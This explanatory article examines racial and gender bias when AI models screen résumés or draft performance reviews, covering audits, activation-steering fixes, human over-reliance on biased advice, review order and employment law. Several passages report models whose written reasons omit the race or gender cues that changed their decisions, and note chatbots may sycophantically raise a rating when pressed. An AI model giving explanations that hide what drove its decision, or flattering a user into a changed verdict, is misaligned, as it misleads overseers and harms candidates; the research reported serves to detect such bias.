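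GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Black candidates did slightly worse than white ones, unlike in the Meta experiment. But this was an outcome audit, which can't separate the effect of indirect cues from real differences in qualifications, so the two results don't conflict. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that its own model selected racial groups at nearly equal rates.

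Even if Dana's manager anonymizes the notes, the model may still infer demographic details from what remains. A mention of a women's network is easy to notice and remove, but a revealing hobby or former college is easier to miss.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A manager who can't remove every clue to a candidate's race or gender might ask the model to explain its decisions, then check the explanations for signs of bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models whose decisions showed a significant gap between groups, using keywords and a second check by GPT-4o. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

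They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In one setting, it chose Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but it never acknowledged race or gender in its explanations. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, with no bias to acknowledge, but a gap of 10 to 11 points is unlikely to be chance.

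In one example, Claude assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both explanations noted about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and an untidy résumé. For Williams, Claude called the core skills "transferable" and recommended an interview. For Baker, it gave more weight to the formatting and the lack of experience at a modern technology company, and rejected him. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

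A model writes its reasoning the same way it writes any other text, so it may leave out factors that affected its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary factual questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time.

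A model's written reasoning may reveal more about how it reached its answer when the task is a difficult calculation, because the model needs the intermediate steps. It doesn't need such steps to judge a résumé, so it can decide first and then write reasons that fit the decision. The same is probably true when it gives someone a 3 for teamwork.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly replicated these findings on the same collection of résumés. Their software asked one language model to suggest traits that might affect decisions, created pairs of résumés that differed in each trait, and tested seven models on them. It flagged a trait if the trait significantly changed a model's decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the answer changed.

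Five of the seven models favoured women, though their output usually didn't mention this preference, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than in the Meta experiment. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement.

Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open than the other models. It cited one race-related trait in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one case it described a candidate called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Arcuschin and colleagues still found that it favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, usually without mentioning this in its reasoning.

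If the reasoning for Dana's scorecard mentioned gender, that would be a useful warning, but not mentioning it would be weak evidence of fairness. Asking for reasons also doesn't reliably reduce bias, as Gerszberg and colleagues found too. In the Singapore study, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose slightly when models had to explain their answers, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change could be chance.

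### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Since instructions failed in the realistic setting, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using information about race and gender. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its layers. The activations for text about a Black candidate differ, on average, from those for text about a white candidate. The researchers identified that difference and held it at a neutral value, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged.

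For race, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, then rescale the list to a length of 1. This gives a direction along which the two groups differ.
3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the point halfway between them.
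4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the halfway point along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

The researchers repeat the process for gender. For a single direction, the last step is:

**new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction**

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model represents text with only one number. It averages 8 for white people and 2 for Black people, and usually varies by 3. The scaled difference is (8 − 2) ÷ 3 = 2, which becomes 1 after rescaling. The midpoint is 5. If Todd Baker's résumé produces 7.4 and Tamika Williams's produces 3.1, the changes are:

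**Baker: 7.4 − (7.4 − 5) × 1 = 5**

**Williams: 3.1 − (3.1 − 5) × 1 = 5**

The model can no longer distinguish the two candidates. If it used only one number, it would also lose all other information about them, but real models use thousands. If a second number represented experience and was 6 for both candidates, it would still be 6 afterwards.

Karvonen and Marks first set the position to zero instead of the halfway point, which left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example above, zero is well outside the range between the two groups, so the model might not handle it normally.

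This method needs access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers could use it only on the four open models. The table shows its effect in the Meta setting and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Black candidates' advantage before | Black candidates' advantage after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
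| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 points | −3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 points | 0.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 points | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |

Karvonen and Marks report that, across all their tests of this method, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. With a single instruction, the largest remaining gap was 5.4 points, in favour of women. Each single-instruction result comes from about 220 pairs of decisions, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

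The method also raised interview rates for both groups. In the Meta setting, Gemma 3 12B had interviewed 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates, and afterwards it interviewed about 67% of both. Removing a preference could explain why the two rates converged, but not why both rose above the higher of the original rates. The researchers did not test whether the model still picked the strongest candidates, and a small drop on a knowledge test doesn't show whether it did.

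Even so, this is much stronger evidence of bias reduction than the researchers found for any of the instructions. They derived the directions from short invented scenarios, and the same directions worked on real résumés, with different companies and with colleges instead of names. They tested only Black and white candidates, men and women, and yes-or-no decisions about IT jobs. The prompts also contained almost no description of the job, which a real employer would normally include.

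Dana's manager can't apply this method in an ordinary chatbot, but an employer that runs an open model on its own computers could, and so could the companies that develop the chatbots. Like masking, the method would still leave the word "abrasive" in her notes.

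## What happens when a manager reviews the AI's assessment

Since neither instructions nor masking reliably remove bias, many employers count on a person to catch the remaining bias. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government recommended keeping a human involved throughout a performance review to lower the risk of discrimination claims. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring process if a person decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. But human review reduces bias only if the reviewer notices and corrects biased assessments without adding their own bias.

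### Following biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 528 US adults in an invented hiring task. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Names and membership of student associations signalled race. All four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, which helped hide the purpose of the study.

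Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places. The first round had no AI advice. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and based the moderate bias on how often three real models preferred white candidates. In the severely biased round, the "AI" recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

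| Advice | Better-paid jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Better-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
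| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and with severely biased advice, they resisted it only a little. When white candidates got two of the three interview places 90% of the time, and the other group got one, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Equal treatment would have given everyone a 75% chance.

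The experiment may make people look more gullible than they are, because the four candidates were about equally good. Following the AI didn't lead participants to a worse choice, and someone who can't separate four résumés might reasonably use its advice as a tie-breaker. A harder test would have the AI recommend a weaker candidate. Still, real promotion decisions are often close, and a reviewer who sees one decision at a time can't see whether the AI keeps favoring the same kind of candidate. Dana's manager has a year's knowledge of Dana and would probably rely on the chatbot less than a stranger with four minutes, but the experiment didn't cover that situation.

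Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who later called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates still shifted choices for better-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have been watching only for the kind of bias they expected.

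Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Even that seems to give people too much credit, since participants closely followed the severely biased version. Many may not have seen it as bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a similar hiring experiment with 260 people, about 60% of whom did not notice that the recommendations were biased.

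### What testing and warnings changed

Everyone in Wilson and colleagues' experiment took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case ones linked to race and social status. Some took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Some employers use the test in bias training, but nobody in the experiment received such training.

The paper supports a weaker claim than the university's account, which says bias dropped 13% when the test came first. Among people who took the test first, preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in better-paid jobs was about 13 points higher, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers found a significant overall link between task order and the kind of job, so the test may have made choices less stereotypical, but they did not show that it made people better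 at resisting the AI. Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience predicted their choices.

Warnings have somewhat better support, though the evidence comes from a very different task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that always erred in the same direction. Telling people how often the AI was wrong protected them better than telling them how often it was right, even though the two figures were equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

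The participants then classified more samples without the AI, and some kept making its mistakes. If the same happens with performance reviews, a manager who approves slanted drafts every year could pick up the slant herself, and her unaided judgement would then be a poor check on the chatbot.

### Recruiters who corrected a skew

Human review sometimes helps. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works, over 27 months and almost 59,000 vacancies. Software offered them a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy. They could work through the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves.

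When recruiters used the list, women in the database were 71% as likely as men to be among the software's top recommendations. They were 79% as likely to be among the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 85% as likely once recruiters had added candidates from their own searches. When recruiters skipped the list, the figure was 81%.

Recruiters chose when to skip, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looked, so the difference between 81% and 85% may reflect the jobs and not the software. The rise from 71% to 79% is more convincing because it comes from the same vacancies. But it is based on outcomes for real people, who may have differed in suitability, and the system hid names, photos and gender from recruiters. The recruiters may have narrowed the gap simply by reading each CV closely.

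Jobindex's recruiters were professionals who chose about 23 people per vacancy from a large database and could turn to other candidates if the list looked poor. A manager who receives one finished review of one employee has much less to compare it with. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, argues that having a human in the process is weak evidence of safety unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Time may be the hardest to secure. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that companies investing in AI review tools probably want to take work off managers.

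### When the manager dislikes the rating

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study would never meet the people they rejected, but Dana's manager has to keep working with her and may override a low rating for that reason alone.

UNSW BusinessThink describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee with help from an algorithm (not a chatbot) that calculated a customer-relationship score. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating, and how much control the managers had. Some could change the final score, some could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, and some could change neither.

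About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. This reluctance was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty. Letting managers change the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. When they could change the algorithm's weights, 63% used the algorithm, and the difference between high and low ratings disappeared.

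These percentages measure how many managers used the algorithm, not how much anyone softened a rating. Suppose an algorithm correctly rates 50 employees high and 50 low. If managers keep 60% of the high ratings and 42% of the low ones, 30 high and 21 low ratings remain. If they then replace every discarded rating with a high one, 79 of the 100 employees end up with a high rating. Even in this worst case, the company could tell staff that an objective algorithm had informed every review.

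Lin and colleagues attribute the effect of changing the weights to a feeling of understanding how the algorithm worked. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the study, gives the same explanation. Neither shows that the resulting ratings were more accurate. A manager who can change the weights could raise them for whatever the employee does well, so some of the restored trust might come from leniency.

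A chatbot makes that even easier. It has no visible weights, and a manager can object to a low rating until the chatbot raises it, instead of rejecting the rating herself. Pulipaka and colleagues' work on sycophancy suggests this might succeed. The temptation is probably stronger when money is involved, since the supervisors Kusterer and Sliwka studied were more generous when their ratings determined a bonus.

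Leniency of this kind can also create a demographic gap that wasn't in the AI's ratings. If managers protect the employees they get on with, and get on best with people like themselves, they will discard low ratings for some groups more often than for others. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but Green and Chen found something similar in an older experiment on criminal justice. Their participants were more willing to follow an algorithm when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for a Black defendant or a low risk for a white one, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024).

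A manager may have good reason to override a rating. Dana's manager, for example, may know that the chatbot has misread her notes. But frequent overrides aren't evidence of careful review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

### Who judges first

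An employer can arrange the work in two ways. The manager can decide the ratings, write down her reasons and then have the chatbot edit the text. Or the chatbot can propose ratings and a draft, which she approves or changes. The manager makes the final decision in both cases, but in the second she sees the chatbot's ratings before she has settled on her own.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people recruited in Spain to rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low for defendants in three criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed clearly one way. The supposed AI system's assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

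| Who answered correctly | Judged before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement, both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Decision with the AI's wrong assessment on screen | 43% | 34% |

Judging before seeing the AI's assessment protected participants from its mistake but also deprived them of its help. But when they then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%, no longer distinguishable from the share in the group that saw the AI first.

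Only 25 of the 150 people ended up agreeing with the AI's error, while 67 chose "medium". A manager could compromise in the same way. If her evidence supports a 5 and the chatbot gives a 2, she may settle on a 3 or a 4, which neither her evidence nor the chatbot's assessment supports. Judging first is therefore likely to help more if she keeps her original rating on file and has to justify any change with evidence.

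Experts, too, are affected by whether they see the AI's assessment before or after forming their own. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others, which weakens the objection that judging first is too slow for a busy manager. But this AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who judged first missed chances to correct their own mistakes. The radiologists who saw its findings from the start did only marginally better, because they followed its mistakes too.

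Order may matter when managers read feedback, as well as when they rate people. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when the summaries came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A manager with comments from six colleagues would do well to read them before asking for a summary.

Having the AI edit afterwards has risks. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied political writing in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* and found that AI help made 2,939 writers seem more opinionated, positive and competent to readers. The writers objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. A manager might likewise approve a polished comment that is stronger or kinder than she intended.

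Suggestions that appear during writing can change the content as well as the tone. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an opinionated autocomplete tool. Writers took up topics the tool had suggested, even in the text they wrote themselves. In interviews, they said they felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. A manager who writes her comments in such a tool hasn't really formed her own judgment before seeing the AI's suggestions.

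The case for judging first is therefore reasonable but indirect:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's answer first pulls people towards it | Experiments with mock criminal cases and X-rays |
| Judging first reduces the harm from wrong advice | The same experiments, though much of the benefit can vanish if people may revise |
| AI help can change a text in ways its writer doesn't want | An experiment on political writing |
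| Employers should start from human-written content and use AI to augment it | Advice from the lawyer David Walton |
| Keeping a person involved lowers legal risk | Advice from lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government |

None of these experiments compares the two arrangements for performance reviews written with a chatbot. Judging first also doesn't correct the manager's own bias. As a partial check, she could give the chatbot masked notes, ask for a rating without revealing hers, and look into any large difference between the two.

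### Legal responsibility

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin in pay, promotion and other conditions of employment, whether or not an employer uses AI. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so an employer can't defend itself merely by showing that it told a chatbot to be neutral. A 2025 executive order made such claims a low priority for federal agencies, but it couldn't remove workers' statutory right to bring them.

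Bloomberg Government notes that recent Supreme Court rulings have made bias suits easier to bring. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the court held that a worker challenging a transfer must show some harm, but not significant harm. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as everyone else. Many of the models in hiring tests favoured women or Black candidates, and a man who loses a promotion because of such a preference can sue too.

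Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers there must also tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so employers there have a legal reason to run matched-pair tests and keep the results.

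California's privacy rules on automated decisions also define human involvement. Businesses already using such systems must follow the rules from 1 January 2027. The person involved must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on a draft she has skimmed would probably not meet this definition.

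In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate workers' performance or to decide on promotion or dismissal. Employers that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform the workers affected. A company that adopts a general-purpose chatbot for such evaluations or decisions may also take on some of a provider's duties.

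The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so employers should check the date in the current text. The Act also requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. Vicente and Matute point out that legislation doesn't yet specify what counts as adequate supervision, so employers have to work out how much time a manager needs for each review.
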